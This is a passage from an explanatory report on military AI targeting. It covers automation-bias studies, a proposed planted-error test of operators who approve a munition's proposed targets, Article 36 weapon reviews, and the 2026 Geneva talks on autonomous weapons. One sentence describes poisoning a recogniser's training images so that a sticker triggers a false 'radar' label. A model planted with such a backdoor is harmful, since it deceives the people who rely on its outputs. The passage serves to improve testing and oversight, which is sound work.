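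A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), separates the two. It gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. It used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to find the right answer themselves. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and the public in 9.0%, but those trials include ones where the advice was right. An army that wants to know how often its operators will accept a bad target needs the rates for trials where the advice was wrong. These were an estimated 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age and AI background.

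In about 45% of trials, each group kept its first answer although the AI's advice was right, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion. This figure probably overstates how much people distrusted the AI, because the cadets' trials seem to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The cadets had 516 trials, close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44%, or about 519).

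Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the description did not predict accuracy in the experiment, because the advice was right or wrong at random either way. An operator who trusts a recogniser because the supplier calls it "extensively tested" could make the same mistake.

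The cadets did better than the public, but the study can't show that their training was the reason. The public sample dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The experiment also didn't measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no warning. The reports about the Minab school describe something like this kind of error, since some staff apparently expected Maven to flag outdated records.

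Evidence on civilian officials is more reassuring about automation bias. In experiments published in 2022, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants, including Dutch civil servants, advice from an algorithm or a human expert, and found no general tendency to follow the algorithm more than the human. This doesn't show that officials catch an algorithm's mistakes, because they might defer equally to both.

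### Planting 200 wrong recommendations

An army can measure supervision directly. Suppose it adds a step in which an operator approves or rejects each target the munition proposes. Testers prepare 4,000 recommendations from recorded flights and know that 3,800 are right and 200 are wrong. The wrong targets include broadcast trucks, cranes, and radars with a bus beside them. Twenty operators each review 200 recommendations, ten of them wrong, without knowing which.

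The testers then repeat the exercise with less time and with tired operators, using new cases of similar difficulty so that nobody can remember the answers. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Condition | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rested, 30 seconds each | 170 of 200 (85%) | 380 of 3,800 (10%) |
| Rested, ten seconds each | 130 of 200 (65%) | 456 of 3,800 (12%) |
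| End of a 12-hour shift, ten seconds each | 96 of 200 (48%) | 494 of 3,800 (13%) |

In the earlier campaign, the recogniser flagged 99 radars and 99 civilian vehicles. Rested operators with 30 seconds would approve about 89 of the radars and 15 of the civilian vehicles, so 14% of strikes would be wrong. Tired operators with ten seconds would approve about 86 radars and 51 civilian vehicles, and 37% of strikes would be wrong. An army that tested only the first condition would badly underestimate the danger of a long night. (The time limit matters outside the laboratory too. +972 Magazine's sources described reviews of about 20 seconds per target in Gaza, though Kahn and colleagues consider early reports of such short reviews probably incorrect.)

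These calculations assume that operators catch the recogniser's real mistakes as often as the planted ones. Real mistakes may be harder to catch, because an image that the recogniser gets wrong may also be hard for a person to judge. Testers should therefore take many of the planted errors from the recogniser's own failures in trials. Each planted error also has to be detectable from what the operator sees, because otherwise the operator could catch it only by guessing.

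A control group should judge the same images without any recommendation. If unaided operators reject 95% of the wrong targets and those who see recommendations reject only 85%, the recommendations are probably misleading them. If both groups reject 85%, the problem is more likely the images, and training against automation bias won't help much.

The rarity of real errors is the hardest thing to reproduce. In the test, one recommendation in 20 is wrong. If the real figure were one in 1,000, operators would approve hundreds of good targets between bad ones and might stop looking closely. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. In a 2005 experiment on visual search, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7%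 of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An army that improves its recogniser may therefore make its supervisors worse at catching the remaining errors. Hiding the 200 errors among 20,000 recommendations would be more realistic, but at 30 seconds per recommendation, the test would take 167 hours of operators' time instead of 33.

Planting errors during ordinary work avoids some of this cost. Airports already do it, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether screeners notice. A benefits office could plant fictitious claims with wrong fraud flags. This would also help the office show that its officials' involvement is more than symbolic, as Article 22 of the GDPR may require. An army should plant wrong targets only in exercises, because in a real operation a weapon might strike one that the operator failed to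 reject.

### Whether supervision can have a score

Some governments and lawyers hold that nobody can score human control, because how much is enough depends on the case. The US paper of 2018 takes this view, which also appeals to people who want stricter rules. Article 36, for example, wants a new legal duty of human control, but it describes its questions as subsidiary tests that don't mark a clear line between sufficient and insufficient control. The answers also affect one another, so a weapon with a broad target profile may need to be limited to a smaller area and a shorter search.

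The crew of a warship's close-in gun, for example, may have only seconds to react to a missile, so they would do badly on a test that required them to review every target. The captain can still exercise considerable control by switching the gun on only during an attack and when no airliner is near. If the operators of every weapon had to catch at least 85% of planted errors, this gun would fail, but a munition used over a crowded city might pass because its operators catch 90%.

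A duty of human oversight protects people only if someone tests whether the oversight works. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation can always defend its arrangement afterwards as the best possible one. A checklist helps only a little, because an auditor can confirm that there is a stop button and that the operator has attended a course on automation bias, yet the operator may still approve half of the wrong targets.

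The reply goes slightly too far, since even an untested duty gives investigators someone to hold responsible. But that doesn't help the driver of the broadcast truck, and holding an operator responsible can be unfair if they had ten seconds and a blurred image. The objection about context applies only to using the same test and pass mark for every weapon. An army can choose a different test and pass mark for each weapon, as long as it does so before seeing the results. For the ship's gun, it could test whether captains switch the gun off when an airliner approaches.

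The objection still partly holds, because testers can plant an error only if they know the right answer. The test therefore covers mistaken identities and overlooked buses, but not most judgements about whether expected harm is excessive. For those judgements, testers can check that the commander had the relevant facts and enough time, without scoring the judgement itself.

Cost is the remaining difficulty. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist and running experiments where it leaves doubt. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a template for documenting who oversees a system and how, and for assessing whether the arrangement is coherent, effective and feasible. An army could use the completed template to decide which parts of its supervision most need a planted-error test. It would have to repeat the test after a major software update or a large change of staff, because the old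 catch rate would have been measured with a different recogniser or different operators.

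## Carrying out the legal review of a weapon

The trials give the army error rates for the recogniser, response times for the recall link and catch rates for the operators. The state must still decide whether and where it may lawfully use the munition. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires every state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

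The article does not prescribe a procedure, but the ICRC suggested one in 2006 in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare*.

### What triggers a review

The review should begin long before the final trials. The ICRC advises a state that builds its own weapons to review them at the design stage, again as prototypes develop, and in any case before it signs a production contract. A state that buys weapons should finish the review before it agrees to the purchase. It can't rely on the opinion of the manufacturer or another government, because it has its own duty to review the weapon.

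"New" means new to the state, so a state must review a munition it buys even if another army has used it for ten years. A weapon also needs a review if it is modified or if the state joins a treaty that may affect the weapon's legality.

Under the ICRC's scheme, the offices that develop and buy weapons must submit them for review, and the reviewers may also start a review themselves. The second power is useful because a project office that is running late has a reason to avoid review by classifying a software update as routine maintenance.

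### Who carries it out

A review needs people who know IHL thoroughly, and the ICRC wants military, medical, technical and environmental experts to contribute. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) compared national procedures in 2017 and found that states organise reviews differently. Since 1974, Sweden has used a standing committee that includes lawyers and medical and technical experts.

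British reviewers work at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, a Ministry of Defence think tank. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK weapon reviews* (2016), the centre is independent of the navy, army and air force chains of command. This protects reviewers from pressure by the service that wants the weapon, but the ministry that pays for it could still put pressure on them.

The U.S. Department of Defense told SIPRI that an authorised attorney must review each intended purchase of a weapon, but that its policy sets no single formal procedure. The army, navy and air force each have their own regulations, so two services could ask different questions about similar munitions. Australia has gone furthest in adapting its procedure to autonomy. Its 2024 guide, quoted by Buchan, extends the review of autonomous weapons to cover the whole period from inception to use in service.

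A committee is slower than a single attorney, but a radar engineer on it might think of broadcast trucks when a lawyer would not. Buchan notes that even a battlefield commander could legally conduct a review with a legal adviser's help. For a weapon that relies on machine learning, however, the two would probably lack the technical knowledge and have no expert to ask.

### The order of the questions

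Reviewers first ask whether a treaty or customary rule specifically bans or restricts the weapon. The ICRC's list of treaties starts with an 1868 declaration on small explosive projectiles and includes the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. One treaty bans weapons that injure mainly through fragments X-rays can't detect. The munition's plastic body doesn't break that rule if its warhead injures people with steel fragments. The ban on cluster munitions doesn't apply either, because the munition carries one warhead. But a munition that lands without disarming itself is as dangerous to a passing farmer as a mine, so reviewers will want to know how often the disarming mechanism fails.

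If no specific rule settles the matter, the reviewers apply the general rules. These forbid weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage, and weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The ICRC also includes the rule on proportionality. Commanders normally apply that rule to each attack, but a weapon's features can determine in advance where a lawful attack is possible. For example, a bomb with a very wide blast will be hard to use lawfully in a town. Most of the munition's review takes place at this second step, because the recogniser's errors determine whether it can tell radars from civilian vehicles.

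If neither step gives an answer, reviewers consider the Martens clause, which refers to the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". Some opponents of autonomous weapons argue that letting a machine kill people violates both, but reviewers have no agreed way to measure public conscience.

According to a post from the ICRC (2019), some states are considering whether reviews must go beyond IHL and also apply human rights law, which traditionally permits much less killing. That would matter for the munition if the government wanted to use it against smugglers outside any armed conflict.

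The ICRC asks for evidence that includes a full technical description of the weapon, the accuracy and reliability of its targeting mechanism, the area it covers, and whether its effects can be limited in time and space. It also asks about the likely injuries and environmental damage. The list predates modern machine learning, so a reviewer should add the software version, the origin of the training images and the error rate for each type of vehicle. The ICRC thinks reviewers should have the power to order more tests if the evidence is incomplete.

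Reviewers assess a weapon's normal or expected use. They don't have to imagine every possible misuse, since people can misuse almost any weapon. An operator who marks a square over a city centre in defiance of orders is misusing the munition. Enemy jamming, however, is part of expected use, so a file without jamming trials is incomplete.

The reviewers can approve the weapon, reject it, demand modifications or approve it with conditions. Conditional approval fits the wording of Article 36, which requires states to determine whether a weapon's use would be prohibited in "some or all circumstances". Few weapons are unlawful in all circumstances, so a commander learns little from approval alone about when a weapon may be used. The ICRC therefore wants any restrictions written into the rules of engagement or operating procedures, where the people who launch the weapon will see them.

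If the review finds that the weapon's expected use would be unlawful, the project should end. A favourable finding doesn't oblige anybody to buy the weapon, and the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) explains that officials may still weigh technical, strategic or ethical advice before they proceed.

### Whether the duty binds every state

Article 36 binds only the parties to the Protocol, and lawyers dispute whether customary law imposes the same duty on other states. More than 170 states have accepted the article, and states had already agreed to something similar in 1868. But custom depends on what states do, and most of the treaty's parties apparently don't conduct reviews. Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to do so.

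The practice of non-parties is stronger evidence of custom, because no treaty obligation could explain it. Buchan finds only two that are known to carry out reviews, Israel and the United States. The United States does so as a matter of policy and has expressly denied that Article 36 reflects customary law. Israel calls reviews the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful weapons, but does not call them a customary duty. On this evidence, the case for a customary rule identical to Article 36 is weak.

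Another possible basis is Article 1 of all four Geneva Conventions, which obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for IHL. Nearly every state has joined the conventions. A state that fields a weapon without checking whether anyone can use it lawfully has hardly ensured respect for IHL. Buchan accepts this argument but considers the resulting duty narrower than Article 36, because it applies just before a weapon enters service and covers only IHL. Goussac and Liivoja, two specialists in weapons law, point out in their 2026 essay *Legal Reviews of Military AI* that the duty is also broader in some respects, because the wording of Article 1 isn't limited to weapons or to the period before their first use. A state bound only by this duty might not have to review the munition at the design stage, but it would have to check a later software update and its planning software.

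### US policy on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon adds a policy review to the legal review for autonomous weapons. Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, senior civilian and military officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They check that the weapon has been tested realistically against an enemy who adapts, and that it will complete an attack within the intended time and area or else stop or request operator input. Certain weapons are exempt from this senior review, including those that defend a ship or base under human supervision. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review but not the legal one.

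These are internal rules that the department can rewrite, and it may already have dropped the requirement for appropriate human judgment. The laws of war would apply to the munition either way. But if the requirement is gone, a US reviewer has one fewer written standard for judging whether operators have enough time and information.

### Whether decision-support software needs a review

Lavender and the Maven Smart System can help people choose targets but can't strike them, so it is unclear whether Article 36 covers these systems. A post from the ICRC (2022) describes two readings of "means or methods of warfare". In the older reading, the term refers to weapons and how armies expect to use them. In the newer one, which the British military lawyer Justin McClelland did much to shape, a "means" can also be equipment that isn't a weapon but directly affects an army's ability to attack.

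Buchan adopts the newer reading, which covers Lavender and two other Israeli systems: Gospel, which identifies buildings as targets, and Where's Daddy?, which tracks people to their homes. All three inform targeting, but people make the final decision. Buchan would exclude software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate. The United States reviews only "weapons or weapon systems", so software that only advises may not undergo legal review there.

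The case for a narrow reading of what needs legal review is partly practical. A headquarters also uses weather forecasts, translation software and spreadsheets to plan attacks, and a legal office that had to review them all would have little time left to review missiles. A person also decides whether to act on the system's advice before a strike. But that person may approve half of the wrong recommendations when tired, and a planning system can contribute to hundreds of strikes a day.

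Buchan's exclusion of maps is harder to apply than it looks, because the same digital map may help a pilot navigate and show planners where the schools are. If the school locations are out of date, the map can contribute to an unlawful strike. A more useful test is whether a wrong output could change the target, weapon or time that a commander chooses. This test would cover the map of schools but not software that schedules engine repairs. Goussac and Liivoja also warn against an overly legalistic approach. In their 2025 post for the Lieber Institute, they recommend Copeland's functional approach, under which a state reviews whatever functions international law regulates.

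### Why a review is essential but insufficient

Goussac and Liivoja consider reviews essential partly because the law requires them and partly because nothing else serves the same purpose. Inspectors verify compliance with the treaty on chemical weapons, but military AI has no such system. In the 1970s, some of the states drafting the Protocol proposed an international body to assess new weapons. The proposal failed, and Article 36 left the task to each state. A government can keep the results of its reviews secret and still reassure others by disclosing how and when it conducts them and which standards it applies. That reassurance is limited because outsiders can't check whether the government followed its own procedure.

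Goussac and Liivoja identify four difficulties with reviewing military AI. The first is breadth, because AI is a set of techniques that armies use in many functions. A review may therefore involve human rights law or the law on self-defence as well as the usual rules on weapons. The legality of a system often depends more on how an army uses it than on its design, which is another reason they want reviews to identify conditions of lawful use.

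Repeated updates are another difficulty. In a traditional review, lawyers assume that the weapon used in the field will match the one they examined. But suppliers increasingly deliver AI as a service and keep retraining it, so the recogniser on a munition launched in June may differ from the one approved in January.

Reliability is hard to establish because AI systems can be opaque, can fail in unfamiliar conditions and can be tampered with. If an enemy slipped altered pictures into the training set, the recogniser might learn to label any vehicle with a certain sticker as a radar. Thousands of ordinary trials would not reveal this unless one of the vehicles happened to carry the sticker.

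Finally, companies hold much of the necessary information and expertise. A manufacturer may know which trucks an early version of the recogniser misidentified but prefer not to tell its customer, for fear of liability or of revealing trade secrets.

Better procedures can reduce all four difficulties, but Goussac and Liivoja see a deeper limit: a review applies existing law and can't create common standards. Competent reviewers in different countries could examine the same munition and accept different error rates. None of them would have the authority to decide how much human involvement the law should require everywhere.

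### An outline decision on the example munition

For the munition, the reviewers would probably approve some uses and prohibit others. The table outlines such a decision. The test results are invented.

| Issue | Evidence accepted | Gap | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telling radars from civilian vehicles | No errors in 29,956 independent trials in desert and the same number on open farmland | No trials in snow, forests or towns | Launch only over desert or open farmland |
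| Vehicles that resemble radars | The munition selected 12 of 300 broadcast trucks | Engineers can't explain why | No launch if a broadcast truck is, or is likely to be, in the square |
| Stopping an attack | Recall worked within two seconds in 99 of 100 trials | The true failure rate could be nearly 5%, and operators need longer than a dive lasts | Commanders may not count on recall once a dive has begun |
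| Excessive civilian harm | Weapons trials established the blast area | No test settles what is excessive | A named commander assesses each square before launch |

The third row shows why reviewers should read the evidence as well as the pass mark. The recall link met its requirement of 99 successes in 100 trials, but one failure in so few trials is weak evidence that failures are rare. The reviewers could ask for more trials of the link. These would not measure the operator's reaction time, so the condition would have to stay.

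Somebody must also be able to check whether the conditions are met. Two officers may disagree about whether a valley with three villages is "open farmland". The reviewers could define the term as land with fewer than five buildings per square kilometre, provided the trials took place on land like that.

The decision should identify the exact software version, the sensors and the three radar models on the target list. Without those details, nobody can tell later whether the munition in the warehouse is the one the reviewers approved.

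### Changes that require a new review

Buchan would require a new review after a material change, such as when cyber defence software starts to pursue attackers on their own networks, but not when engineers make a drone lighter to save fuel. Whether a weight change is material depends on the weapon. A lighter munition might dive along a different path, and the tests of whether it stays inside its square would then no longer apply.

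For the munition, the decision could name the changes in advance.

*Retraining* the recogniser should always trigger at least a comparison with the approved version. If both versions make ten mistakes on the same 10,000 images but only two of the mistakes are the same, the error rate hasn't changed, yet the new version makes eight mistakes that no commander has been warned about. Comparing the new version only with the one just before it isn't enough, because twelve monthly updates that each look minor, changing 0.5% of the answers, could together change up to 6%.

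A new sensor changes the data the recogniser relies on, so the earlier trials no longer show how the recogniser will behave. The reviewers should require new trials even if the manufacturer describes the sensor as a better version of the old one.

*A new region* is easy to overlook because the munition itself has not changed. If the army moves from farmland to snow-covered forest, it is using the weapon outside the conditions of its approval. The ICRC also recommends a new review when there is new evidence about a weapon's performance or effects, so one strike on a broadcast truck should prompt a new review even if it happens in an approved area.

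### Putting the requirements into a contract

The reviewers' conditions bind the army, but they bind the manufacturer only if the army writes them into the contract. The army has the most bargaining power before it signs. In announcing a SIPRI report on buying military AI, the United Nations' disarmament office says that procurement is the stage at which states conduct legal reviews, check the evidence and specify how people and machines will interact (UNODA, 2026). States are trying to buy AI faster, which leaves less time for all three.

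A contract for the munition might contain these terms:

- The army makes the final payment only if the munition passes the sealed test set.
- The manufacturer hands over the records of failed trials as well as successful ones, and describes the training data.
- The manufacturer sends no software update to the munitions without 60 days' notice and a list of the test cases on which the answers changed.
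- The legal reviewers may order further tests at an agreed price.
- The manufacturer reports serious faults within 24 hours, including faults that other customers find.

A manufacturer may resist the last term because its other customers expect secrecy. Goussac and Liivoja report that contracts and proprietary claims can stop companies sharing information with states. The army could accept a description of the fault without the customer's name, but it should be less flexible about failed trials, because a reviewer who sees only the successes can't judge how the munition fails.

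The term on updates also affects the workload. If the manufacturer releases an update every two weeks and each review takes three weeks, a year's updates take 78 weeks to review. The army could group the updates into two releases a year, with a faster procedure for urgent security fixes.

If the manufacturer breaks the contract, the army can withhold payment or sue, but it can't transfer the legal duty to the manufacturer. A state that launches a badly tested munition remains responsible for the strike, whatever the manufacturer promised.

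### The text adopted in Geneva

On 4 September 2026 the GGE on LAWS adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, which sets out elements of a possible international instrument. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports the Dutch foreign minister as saying that 128 countries had agreed to it. Those countries are the whole membership of the weapons convention under which the group met. Agreement by consensus requires only that no state block the text, so some of the 128 may not have endorsed it.

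Under the report, weapons and other technology "operating together" count as a lethal autonomous weapon system if they can find, choose and fatally attack a target without their human operator intervening. The December 2025 draft had required the parts to be "functionally integrated". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) warns that the looser wording might bring a whole network of sensors and analysis software under the definition, and so perhaps under Article 36. For instance, reviewers may have to treat a separate drone that watches the square for the munition as part of the weapon.

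According to a United Nations transcript, the chair also explained that whether a system is covered depends on its capability rather than its purpose. A weapon that waits for an operator's approval only because of a software setting could therefore be covered. A system that chooses its own targets from a class, as the munition does, is also covered. A system that attacks a group of targets that people have already chosen may not be.

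States kept changing the passages on review and testing. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one debate that week, they argued over single adjectives. The table compares the December draft with what followed.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Changes up to 4 September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal review | States "should" conduct one | The chair reworded it to allow for states' differing obligations; Türkiye later listed it among the paragraphs that use "must" |
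| Modified weapons | Review changes with a "significant impact" on targeting functions or expected effects | The chair chose "material" as the clearer term |
| Testing | Include "realistic simulations" | The July draft covered realistic and variable environments; states then argued over whether simulations were always necessary and had to be realistic |
| Predictability and reliability | No separate requirement | The July draft required targeting functions to be "adequately" predictable and reliable; the chair later clarified the disputed terms |
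| Weapons that can't be used lawfully | States "shall refrain" from making or acquiring them | The chair deleted the paragraph |

In January, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) recorded a complaint that the draft treated reviews and testing as recommendations. The change from "should" to "must" addresses that complaint, but it changes less than it appears to. Hours before the adoption, Türkiye, which hasn't joined the Protocol, stated that "must" only reflected each state's existing obligations and that accepting the text didn't make it customary law. Ukraine had argued that week that reviews were becoming an international standard anyway, because some states outside the Protocol conduct them well while some parties have no procedure.

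The United Kingdom suggested the word "material", arguing that reviewers already know the term, but they still can't tell from it whether 20 changed answers in 10,000 are material. "Adequately" is just as open. Australia explained that a system should be predictable enough to inform human judgement and keep its effects lawful, which describes the requirement's purpose but doesn't set a threshold for testing.

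The deleted paragraph would have followed naturally from a failed review. In the United Nations transcript for 3 September, the chair explains that it was removed because some states rejected "shall" for sounding like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties they already had. Austria and Brazil regretted its removal.

### The November conference and the case for binding rules

Supporters of a treaty wanted to begin negotiating from this text. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to do so, up from 42 a year earlier. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) considered the text sufficient for this purpose, although it didn't fully reflect the progress states had made.

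The convention's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist reports that the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write an instrument. States will decide only after it is drafted whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss president of the conference defended this as a significant step forward, given that any state could block a decision. The ICRC regretted the outcome, and Stop Killer Robots called the new mandate diluted.

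Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that want a binding protocol. They have wide support, though the exact number depends on what counts as support. Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states as supporters in its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

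They mainly argue that states wrote the existing law for human decisions and that it leaves too much unsettled when software selects the target. National reviews can't fill that gap, because each ministry interprets the law for its own weapons. The ICRC adds that a text that only restates IHL would omit the safeguards the ICRC considers most important, which cover attacks against people and the kinds of object a weapon may target.

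The United States favoured voluntary norms at the conference, and Russia maintained that existing law already governs these weapons. Türkiye opposed using the group's work as a step towards a treaty, and said references to human control shouldn't be read as requiring constant direct control of a weapon. Opponents can fairly point out that a treaty without the main military powers wouldn't bind the armies most likely to use such weapons. A voluntary text that those powers accept might influence their reviewers more.

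Testers need requirements to be precise as much as they need them to be binding. A binding protocol that required "adequately predictable" weapons would still let every army choose its own threshold, so a voluntary annex with agreed test methods might be more useful to testers. But a voluntary annex would give governments that conduct no reviews little reason to start, and they could not be held legally responsible for ignoring it. The best result for civilians would be a binding duty to test and review, with methods that experts could update without renegotiating the treaty.

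An army that buys the munition in 2027 can't wait for the answer. The ICRC notes that some reviewers already consider likely changes in the law, to avoid paying for a weapon that a treaty may soon restrict. Reviewers could insist on a design that lets the army later shorten the search, remove a target profile or add an approval step, and on a contract that sets the price of those changes.
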